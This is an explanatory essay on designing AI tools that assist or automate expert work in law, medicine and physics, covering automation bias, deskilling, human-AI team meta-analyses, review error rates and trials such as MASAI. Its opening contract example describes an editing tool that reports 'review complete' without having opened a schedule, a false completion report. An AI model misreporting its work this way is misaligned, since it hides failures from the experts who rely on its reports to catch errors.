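# Automation or Assistance: Designing AI Tools for Expert Work, and the Risk of Tools That Put Finishing Before Being Right

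## Assisting an expert and doing the expert's work

Doctors, lawyers, programmers and engineers now do much of their work with artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Most of these tools run on large language models, programs that learn to read and write from huge quantities of text and can also take actions when connected to other software. A tool can do part of the expert's work, which is called automation, or it can help the expert do the work better while the expert still makes the judgments, which is called augmentation or assistance. The hope is that augmentation leads to complementarity, where the expert and the tool together do better than either alone. Most products combine automation and augmentation, and the mix determines what the expert still checks and therefore which of the tool's mistakes are likely to be caught.

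### One contract, three tools

A company wants to buy a software service, and the supplier has sent a forty-page draft contract. The company's lawyer has to find the clauses that put the company at risk and get them changed. Under clause 14, the supplier must pay at most three months' fees if the service fails, but the company normally insists on a limit of twelve. A schedule at the back, which few people read, frees the supplier from any liability for lost data.

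A tool that finds contract clauses extracts those on liability, renewal and termination, and shows each beside the company's standard wording and the wording of earlier contracts. The lawyer then decides whether a term such as "three months" is a real risk in this deal and what to do about it. Lawyers can check an entry with a click and a minute's reading, because they only need to confirm that the clause appears in the contract as displayed. The tool's weakness is that it can miss a clause, and if it leaves a schedule off the list, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

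A recommending tool does the same search and adds advice, such as asking for twelve months' fees and settling for six. The lawyer sees an answer before forming one, and the decision narrows to accepting, changing or rejecting it. The lawyer can check that the tool has quoted clause 14 correctly as easily as before. Checking whether six months is an acceptable fallback is harder, because the lawyer has to work out what a failure would cost this particular company, which is the judgement the company hoped to speed up.

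An editing tool rewrites clause 14 of a contract, saves a new version and displays "review complete". The lawyer then has to decide whether to send the contract to the other side. Tracked changes, if the product offers them, show every alteration but not the clauses the tool should have changed and didn't. To find out whether the review is complete, the lawyer would have to review all forty pages of the contract again.

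That two-word message is a completion report, which is a tool's statement that a task is done, tested or verified. A completion report is false if the state of the work, or the tool's own record, does not support it. This one is false if the tool never opened the schedule, even if every word of the new clause 14 is right.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A tool may take over a little or a lot of the work at any stage. The three contract tools fit these stages as follows.

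| Stage | Finding tool | Recommending tool | Editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Tool finds the clauses | Tool finds the clauses | Tool finds the clauses |
| Analysing it | Tool lines up the wording; lawyer weighs the risk | Tool rates the risk | Tool rates the risk |
| Choosing an action | Lawyer | Tool proposes; lawyer decides | Tool |
| Carrying it out | Lawyer | Lawyer | Tool |

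Later researchers combined how many stages a tool automates and how much of each stage it automates into a single measure, the degree of automation. The degree rises as a tool reaches later stages and as the person has less say within a stage. An editing tool that waits for the lawyer to approve each change therefore has a lower degree of automation than one that saves the whole file before the lawyer has approved any changes, although both reach the last stage.

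How much of the work a tool automates does not depend on how clever its underlying program is. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) built a set of aids that closely parallels the contract tools. They asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which nine kinds of malfunction could occur. One group worked by hand, and the others used one of three aids, all of which diagnosed the fault. The first aid left the rest to the student, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third listed the actions and carried them out once the student had confirmed them.

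Language models make the same variation easy, because one model can power all three contract tools. A developer can instruct it to list and quote clauses, ask it for advice as well, or give it permission to change the file and let it run until it stops. The tool moves from one stage to the next when someone changes the instructions, the permissions and the screen the lawyer sees, while the model stays the same. A buyer who knows only which model a product uses therefore knows little about what the product leaves for the expert to do. Even at the last stage, an editing tool has to find clauses and decide how to respond to them before it can edit anything, and its designer can show the lawyer those intermediate results or hide them.

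### Relying too much, too little, and without checking

Overreliance means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong. For example, the lawyer might agree to a six-month fallback because the tool proposed it, in a deal where a single failure would cost the company two years' fees. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right, as when the lawyer dismisses a correct warning about the schedule because the last several warnings were pointless. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called these failings misuse and disuse, and traced disuse largely to false alarms, which are likely when designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose one contract in fifty has a certain defect, and a tool flags every defective contract but also one in ten of the sound ones. In a thousand contracts it raises 20 true flags and 98 false ones, so about five flags in six are wrong.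 A lawyer who learns to ignore the flags is behaving reasonably, but will also ignore the 20 true ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the expert acts on bad advice, as when the lawyer sends out the fallback offer even though a note in the company's file forbids anything below twelve months. In an error of omission, the expert misses something because the tool did not flag it, as with the schedule that was missing from the list. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can make commission errors in different ways. Some never look at the other evidence, some look and discount it, and some look without taking it in. A link to the source clause may help a lawyer who would otherwise not have looked, but it will help much less if the lawyer opens the clause and misses the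 problem.

Whether people check a tool's output depends partly on how much time and effort it takes. In the life-support simulation, checking took little effort because a student could test most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds after a mouse click. Checking the finding tool's output takes similarly little effort, at least for the clauses it did find. Checking the editing tool's "review complete" takes almost as much work as doing the review without the tool.

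Deskilling is slower and harder to see within a single task. It occurs when experts who rely on a tool lose the ability to work without it, or when trainees who rely on one never acquire that ability. A senior lawyer who has approved machine edits for three years may no longer notice a missing exception in a liability clause, and a junior who began with the editing tool may never have learned to look for one.

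### Where these ideas come from

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is older than useful computers. In 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University planned a research programme for American air-traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day, including detection, perception, improvisation and inductive reasoning, and six in which machines surpassed people, including speed, power, routine work and deduction. It also describes four possible futures for the human controller, ranging from a fully automatic system with no operators, through a human who monitors the machines, to a human who keeps the critical decisions and has much better displays and computers to help make them.

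The Fitts list became famous, and designers still use versions of it to divide tasks between people and machines. It no longer describes machines well, since language models can now improvise and generalise from examples well enough to draft contracts. A less famous passage has held up better. Fitts and colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down, because people with little to do grow bored and inattentive. They suggested that engineers consider the reverse arrangement, in which the machine monitors the person and prevents dangerous mistakes. In contract review, the lawyer would read the draft first, and the tool would then point out what the lawyer had overlooked.

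Nine years later, the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider considered how people and computers could share the work of thinking. In the spring and summer of 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. He admitted that a record of one man's work was thin evidence. He also expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most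 things, and guessed that it might last ten years or five hundred.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) named augmentation and defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. He listed attorneys among the people he meant to help. In his best-known illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which draws each view the architect asks for and computes that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart also insisted that the goal was to improve the combination of a trained person, tools, language and methods of work, so a better machine was only one of several ways to get a better result.

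Some of the sharpest criticism of automation came from research on factories and cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of automated industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can increase the problems of its human operator.

1. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them.
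2. Two duties remain above all: watching the automatic system, and taking over when it goes wrong. A takeover comes when conditions are already abnormal, so it calls for more skill than ordinary running does, and for a lighter workload.
3. Automation meanwhile removes the practice. Manual skill decays without use, and working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Former manual operators can live for a while on what they learned before; their successors will have nothing to live on.
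4. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act quickly on an alarm has no such preparation.
5. Watching does not make up for this. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. And if the owner installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for telling its good decisions from its bad ones.

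Bainbridge's last irony follows from these steps. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training that person.

Bainbridge's argument is a chain of reasoning supported by scattered studies, most of them about processes that require a quick response. A lawyer reviewing a contract usually has more time, and Bainbridge granted that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The point about the missing picture therefore matters less in an office than in a control room. The points about lost practice and about judging a system that is supposed to be better than oneself apply even without an emergency, and they closely fit the lawyer with the editing tool. Bainbridge's passing remark that automatic systems should fail obviously fits too. Automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating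 for it until it is beyond control, and a false completion report hides a failure in much the same way.

### How experts use AI in late 2026

The first widely used tools of the current generation were chat assistants. An expert asked a question and read the answer, but still made the decisions and carried them out. Experts now also use agents, which take a goal, plan the steps, operate other software and can work unattended for hours before reporting back. PYMNTS's *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* (August 2026) described legal agents that were already reviewing contracts and handling discovery (the search for documents in a lawsuit), and raising new questions about liability.

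Individual use is close to universal in some professions, though firms have gone less far. The legal publisher LexisNexis surveyed 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom for *Scaling up* and reported that 94 per cent had adopted generative AI. LexisNexis sells such tools, but it also found that regular use had done little to ease lawyers' worries about inaccurate output. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reported that 28 per cent of US firms with 20 or more lawyers say they have fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Some lawyers no longer choose case by case whether to use AI. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) cited LexisNexis survey data in which 15 per cent of lawyers at large commercial firms described themselves as completely dependent on AI to do their work.

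## Deciding which parts of the work to hand over

Designers can build a tool to help experts do their work better or to replace them. A tool that assists has to leave the expert something worth doing, while one that replaces the expert has to be right without help. Advocates of assistance expect an expert and a tool together to outperform either one alone, and advocates of replacement expect the expert's involvement to eventually make the results worse. Researchers have tested both expectations in more than a hundred experiments, and the findings depend largely on whether the expert or the tool was better at the task to begin with.

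### The argument for assistance

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, do their jobs without oversight, and few people miss the skills they replaced. Collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chain saws, multiply their users' skill and are useless or dangerous without it. Autor and Manyika accept automation that works but object to automation that nearly works. If a tool attempts a whole job and sometimes fails, an expert has to stand by to take over, and the tool gives that expert little help when it fails. A collaboration tool can be useful long before it is reliable, because it is designed to be used by an expert.

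Autor and Manyika's main example is CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. In an experiment by MIT researchers, it performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. (Autor and Manyika write that accuracy declined, but in the sentence they quote, the researchers report only that it did not improve.) They offer two explanations. First, radiologists could not tell when to defer to the tool, so they often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. Second, its designers built it to read scans as a radiologist does, but without the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also use. When the tool and a radiologist disagreed, the radiologist could only pick one of the two answers, whereas two doctors would have discussed the case.

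Autor and Manyika find the same contrast in the cockpit. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended. The startled crew, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, then stalled an airworthy plane. A head-up display is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one graphic. The pilot keeps flying while using it, so if the display fails during a landing, there is no sudden handover. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when they use automatic landing systems. But they give no figures, and pilots may use the two systems in different conditions.

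Other economists defend assistance by asking who gains from the work. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that machines built to imitate people compete with them and weaken their bargaining power, while machines that extend what people can do keep them needed, so they can claim a share of what they produce. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson argued that the market leans too far towards automation, partly because the American tax system taxes spending on equipment and software more lightly than spending on wages. They wanted governments to even out those taxes and fund research on tools that make workers more capable. These arguments are about pay and power, so a hospital could accept all of them and still find that a machine working alone misses fewer tumours.

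### The argument for replacement

Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a limited case for replacement in *The Robot Doctor Will See You Now* (2025). They cited experiments in which AI alone did better than doctors using the same AI, and proposed separating the roles. In some cases the AI would start, for instance by gathering the patient's history, and the doctor would then take over, while in others the doctor would start. The AI would handle some routine cases alone.

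Professional bodies resist that last step. The American Medical Association promotes the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them. An article in Medical Economics disputes the assumption that having a physician work alongside a tool makes it safer. It argues that adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone at a task.

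Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents, goes much further. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), it argues that technologies follow from what is possible and profitable more than from anyone's choice. It says tools that help workers may come first, but systems that can do the whole job will eventually be better value, and firms or countries that refuse them will lose to those that don't. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its argument is also about the long-run result of competition, so it is little help to a law firm deciding what to hand over this year. Firms can also lose by automating too early. Autor and Manyika recall the "factory of the future" that General Motors opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. General Motors shut the plant in 1992.

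### How people and AI perform together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive number means the human-AI team did better than whatever it is compared with.

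| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

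The tools helped people by a fair amount, but a person and an AI working together did not usually outperform the stronger of the two working alone. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to find out which was stronger and use only that one.

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a hotel review is fake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Human-AI teams had performance losses in the decision tasks and seem to have had gains in the creation tasks, although the estimated gain is based on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because creation tasks are easier to divide. Writing a document takes some insight, which the person supplies, and a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can do just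 as well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then had to choose between them.

The relative strength of person and AI mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who changed only the task and kept the same screen, participant pool and AI accuracy. In sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a task well also know when to distrust the AI. If so, advocates of assistance are right about the tasks that experts still do better than AI, and advocates of replacement are right about the tasks that AI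 now does better. Each new model changes which tasks those are, so a division of labour that made sense in 2024 may not make sense now.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance, and their average result, +0.22, could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87). The disappointing overall average therefore comes mostly from people weighing a machine's answer against their own, and is weak evidence about teams that divide the work.

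It may also describe people who never had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same studies and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Teams did somewhat better than the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got that feedback (g = 0.12) and somewhat worse when they did not (g = −0.17), though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The contrast was sharper among studies in which the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. Still, a lawyer who uses one tool for a year has far more opportunity to learn its weaknesses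 than a participant with 30 cases, if someone tells the lawyer how the cases turned out.

Doctors using language models show much the same pattern. The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional references.

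Later studies found clearer benefits. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Feuerriegel pooled 15 studies published up to June 2025, covering 498 physicians, and found a small but reliable improvement over physicians without a language model (g = 0.20). In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) review the research since then and cite two 2026 meta-analyses, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Both found that clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. Effects varied a great deal between models and kinds of case, and both the risk of bias and the tendency to publish only favourable results remained substantial.

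It is harder for a doctor using AI to outperform the AI alone than to outperform a doctor without it. Bokov and colleagues describe a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. They also describe a 2026 trial that found no automatic advantage over AI alone, whether the clinician or the AI gave the first opinion. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, also found that full complementarity was rare, and that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

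Autor and Manyika cite an exception, a study of 2,133 medical cases in which doctors and AI together were right 15 to 20 per cent more often than AI alone. The researchers collected diagnoses from doctors and AI models separately and combined them by calculation, although Autor and Manyika describe the study as a trial in which doctors reviewed the AI's suggestions. No doctor had to decide whether to believe the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the gain to people and AI making systematically different errors, which tend to cancel out. Doctors therefore have knowledge that the models lack, but having a doctor review a model's answer may not be a good way to add it.

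### When review adds errors

A competent reviewer can make a good tool's results worse. Suppose a contract tool assesses 1,000 clauses and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. A lawyer reviews every assessment, corrects 40 per cent of the errors, and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the right answers. The review removes 40 errors but introduces 45, so the total rises from 100 to 105.

1. The tool makes 100 errors. The lawyer corrects 40 of them, and 60 remain.
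2. The tool gets 900 clauses right. The lawyer changes 45 of those to something wrong.
3. The final result contains 60 + 45 = 105 errors, or 10.5 per cent, against 10 per cent with no review at all.

The general rule follows in two lines. Call the tool's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and the rate of wrong overrides w. After review, the share of wrong answers is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. That is smaller than e only if

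**e × c > (1 − e) × w**

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add. Most of a good tool's answers are right, so the reviewer has few errors to fix and many correct answers that they could wrongly change. The table shows how low the rate of wrong overrides must be for review to help.

| Tool's error rate | Highest tolerable w if the reviewer catches 40% of errors | Highest tolerable w if the reviewer catches every error |
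|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.1% | 42.9% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The hotel and bird experiments illustrate this rule well because the AI had the same error rate in both, 27 per cent. On the hotel reviews, the team was four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, so participants must have overturned at least 5.5 per cent of its correct answers, even if they caught none of its errors. On the birds, the team was 17 points more accurate than the AI, so participants must have caught at least 63 per cent of its errors, even if they never overturned a correct answer.

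Even a careful reviewer can override a correct answer. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of them right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. After the final runs, the researchers discovered that two of the questions had left a convention open, so more than one answer was defensible, and they widened the marking key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen. A reviewer who conscientiously compared such an answer with a single reference solution could have overturned good work. When only one answer in 50 is wrong, a reviewer who finds it but wrongly overturns two others makes the result worse.

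The rule treats all errors as equally serious, but in real work they seldom are. The company may lose a fortune if the tool overlooks unlimited liability, while a lawyer who overrides a sound clause may only waste an afternoon on needless negotiation. Suppose that each uncaught error costs five times as much as a wrong override. In the example above, review then prevents 40 × 5 = 200 units of loss and causes 45, so it is worth doing if the lawyer's time costs less than the 155 units saved, even though it increases the number of errors. But a wrong override can also do more harm than the mistake the reviewer was trying to prevent, as when it leads to a needless biopsy or delays a product launch.

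A designer can also reduce wrong overrides directly, for example by asking reviewers to write down the evidence for a change or get a colleague's agreement. If that halved the lawyer's wrong overrides to 2.5 per cent but also lowered the catch rate from 40 to 35 per cent, the final error rate would still fall to 8.75 per cent, which is lower than with no review.

### Dividing the work by case

Review can also help more if experts check only the assessments the tool marks as uncertain. Suppose the contract tool marks 200 of its 1,000 assessments this way, and those 200 contain 70 of its 100 errors. The lawyer reviews only those 200, as accurately as before, correcting 28 of the 70 errors and missing 42. The lawyer also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 130 right answers, which adds between six and seven errors. The other 800 assessments keep their 30 errors. The total is about 79 errors,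 compared with 100 with no review and 105 with a review of everything, and the lawyer does a fifth of the reading that a full review would require.

The gain comes entirely from the tool marking the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If its marks were random, the 200 clauses would contain only 20 errors, and the review would again do slightly more harm than good. A buyer should therefore test the marks before relying on them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that when human quiz players and their AI teammates disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to useless for telling who was right.

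The MIT radiology experiment points to the same division. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the predictions did not do so consistently. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. A blurred image is likely to cause errors in both, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

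Splitting the cases works because it demands less of people. To combine two judgements well, a radiologist must know how reliable each is in the case at hand and how much they overlap. A hospital can split the cases knowing only whether the radiologist or the tool does better on each type, which it can work out in advance from past results. Autor and Manyika conclude from the same experiment that designers should build tools that communicate better. That might work, and the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues gives some reason for hope, but a hospital cannot assume it has worked until its own radiologists do better with the tool than the tool does alone.

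The largest test of dividing work by case is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10, with one radiologist reading those scored 1 to 9 and two reading those scored 10.

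The most important outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The trial therefore established that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, but the 12 per cent cut in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

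Other results were more clearly favourable. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that AI reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44 per cent. Most of that saving came from the split, because most women's mammograms now needed one reading instead of two.

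A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it does not show that AI can replace radiologists, though it is sometimes taken as support for doing so. The AI decided how many readings each mammogram got and replaced most of the second readings. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the work this way and how much came from the marking. Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal that AI handle some cases alone goes beyond this evidence.

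A law firm could copy the arrangement by sending ordinary contracts to one lawyer and risky ones to two. It would also need an equivalent of the two-year follow-up, because nobody would notice at the time if the risk score wrongly marked a contract as ordinary. The simplest substitute is to have a second lawyer read a random sample of the ordinary contracts and count what the first one missed. If the firm went further and left the ordinary contracts to the tool alone, its lawyers would also lose the routine practice that builds and maintains their skill.

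### Dividing the work by stage

A designer can instead give the tool the same part of every case. The contract tool that only finds clauses works this way, and so does the head-up display, which gathers and combines the readings and leaves the flying to the pilot. Because the tool doesn't answer the case itself, the expert has no answer to accept or reject, and so can't make the wrong overrides that spoil so many reviews.

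Handing the search for clauses to a tool also removes a safeguard, because the lawyer cannot judge a clause the tool has missed. A stage is therefore a good candidate for handing over when the tool does it better than the expert and someone can measure the tool's misses at that stage separately.

Current models handle some stages of a case better than others. Bokov and colleagues had eight language models write second opinions on 190 difficult published medical cases, then used a model adjusted to match physicians' ratings to score the 3,040 reports from 0 to 3 on several criteria. For the range of possible diagnoses, 81 per cent of the reports scored 3, as did 90 per cent for coherent reasoning. For the final clinical conclusion, 63 per cent scored only 0 or 1. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the scoring model had learned from a limited set of physicians' ratings and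 was itself one of the eight models under test. The gap is still wide enough to suggest asking such a tool for the possible diagnoses and the evidence on each, and leaving the conclusion to the physician.

In theoretical physics, the boundary instead lies between setting up a calculation and carrying it out. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists construct a theory, ask the right questions of it, turn those questions into definite calculations and only then calculate. They suggest that some agents may already calculate better than the best human researchers. Yet as of October 2026 no autonomous agent had made a notable breakthrough in the field, and the researchers still see a need for experts in the earlier steps. One of their problems is to calculate a quantity in a model of a four-dimensional black hole. A published paper had solved the five-dimensional version, and one of its authors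 needed about a day to adapt the old equations and solve the new ones by computer. The researchers estimate that the few other experts able to do this would have needed several days. If an agent does this step, the physicist can spend that time deciding whether the four-dimensional case is worth studying.

Medicine and physics differ here partly because a calculation has an answer that others can check. A clinician has to weigh incomplete evidence and different risks, and the outcome may stay unclear for months. Reviewing a commercial contract is closer to the medical case. A tool may be very good at listing the possible problems with a clause, but which ones to contest depends on what losses the client could withstand.

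### Letting the expert choose

The designer can also let the expert decide, case by case, which parts of the work to hand over. Most chat assistants and coding agents work this way. Experts know the work, but they may not know the tool well enough to choose well.

Gor and colleagues tested this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer by itself as soon as it was confident, and a wrong answer barred the whole team from answering that question. Players could not see the answer beforehand but could mute the teammate for the rest of the game, so they were deciding whether to let the AI work unsupervised.

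The teams decided fairly well whether to mute the AI. Eight of the nine scored more than the researchers estimate they would have with the AI left on throughout. The ninth, a strong team, muted it so readily that it scored less than its estimate. The teams captured 79 per cent of the gain available with perfect foresight. They muted more on subjects where the AI was weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let it answer on literature and military history. However, their timing was poor. Only 9 per cent of the mutings came at the best moment. Nearly three-quarters came too late, after the AI may already have lost the team points, and 18 per cent came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty. Some teams gave up on the AI after a few bad answers near the start, even though it would have helped them later.

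In the other part of the game, players gave their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates and settled on a final one. The players' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59 per cent. The final answers were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 78 per cent that a team would have reached by always picking the better of its two AI teammates. Vaccaro and colleagues rarely found such complementarity in decision tasks where the AI was stronger than the people. The question writers had made it more likely by choosing questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses. The AI's error rate also helped, because an AI that is wrong 41 per cent of the time gives a knowledgeable reviewer plenty to correct.

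Teams also got better at choosing between their two AI teammates when these disagreed, picking the right one 27 per cent of the time at first and 75 per cent by the end. They learned quickly because quiz players see the right answer within minutes, as do participants in the experiments with feedback that Berger and colleagues examined. A programmer who runs tests also gets quick feedback, but a lawyer may wait years for a dispute to show whether a clause was sound, and usually no dispute comes. An employer that lets its lawyers choose when to delegate therefore has to supply feedback itself. For instance, a senior colleague could re-examine some of the delegated contracts each month and tell the lawyers how often the tool was right on each type of clause.

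## Deciding what the tool shows the expert

A contract tool can present the same analysis to a lawyer as evidence, a recommendation or an amended draft. If the analysis is right, the lawyer finishes fastest with the draft and slowest with the evidence alone. If it is wrong, the order may reverse, because a lawyer who has seen only the draft has to reconstruct the reasoning before finding the mistake. Aviation researchers measured both effects before language models existed, often with professional pilots, who have less time than lawyers and more at stake.

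### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

Ice can make an aircraft's wings or tailplane stall, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. After a wing stall the pilot pushes the nose down and adds power, but after a tailplane stall the pilot pulls back and raises the flaps. Pilots often cannot see the tailplane, yet 93 per cent of the 386 regional airline pilots who answered one survey relied mainly on looking for ice. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a project to detect ice from changes in how the aircraft handles. As part of the project, the human-factors researcher Nadine Sarter and her group tested two ways of showing pilots the result.

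Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the way icing shakes the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied when the ice appeared, whether the autopilot was on and how familiar the icing condition was.

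Both displays helped when they were accurate and did harm when they were inaccurate. Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. At 70 per cent reliability, those rates imply an overall stall rate of about 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39 per cent, which is higher than the rate without an aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83 per cent of the time to break even, and perhaps more often, since pilots would probably rely more on a better aid.

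Wrong information did more harm with the command display than with the status display, and more when the icing was unfamiliar, though Bragg and colleagues do not break down those stall rates by display. A pilot with the status display still had to work out a response from the location of the ice, which probably gave them a chance to notice that the shaking did not fit the diagnosis.

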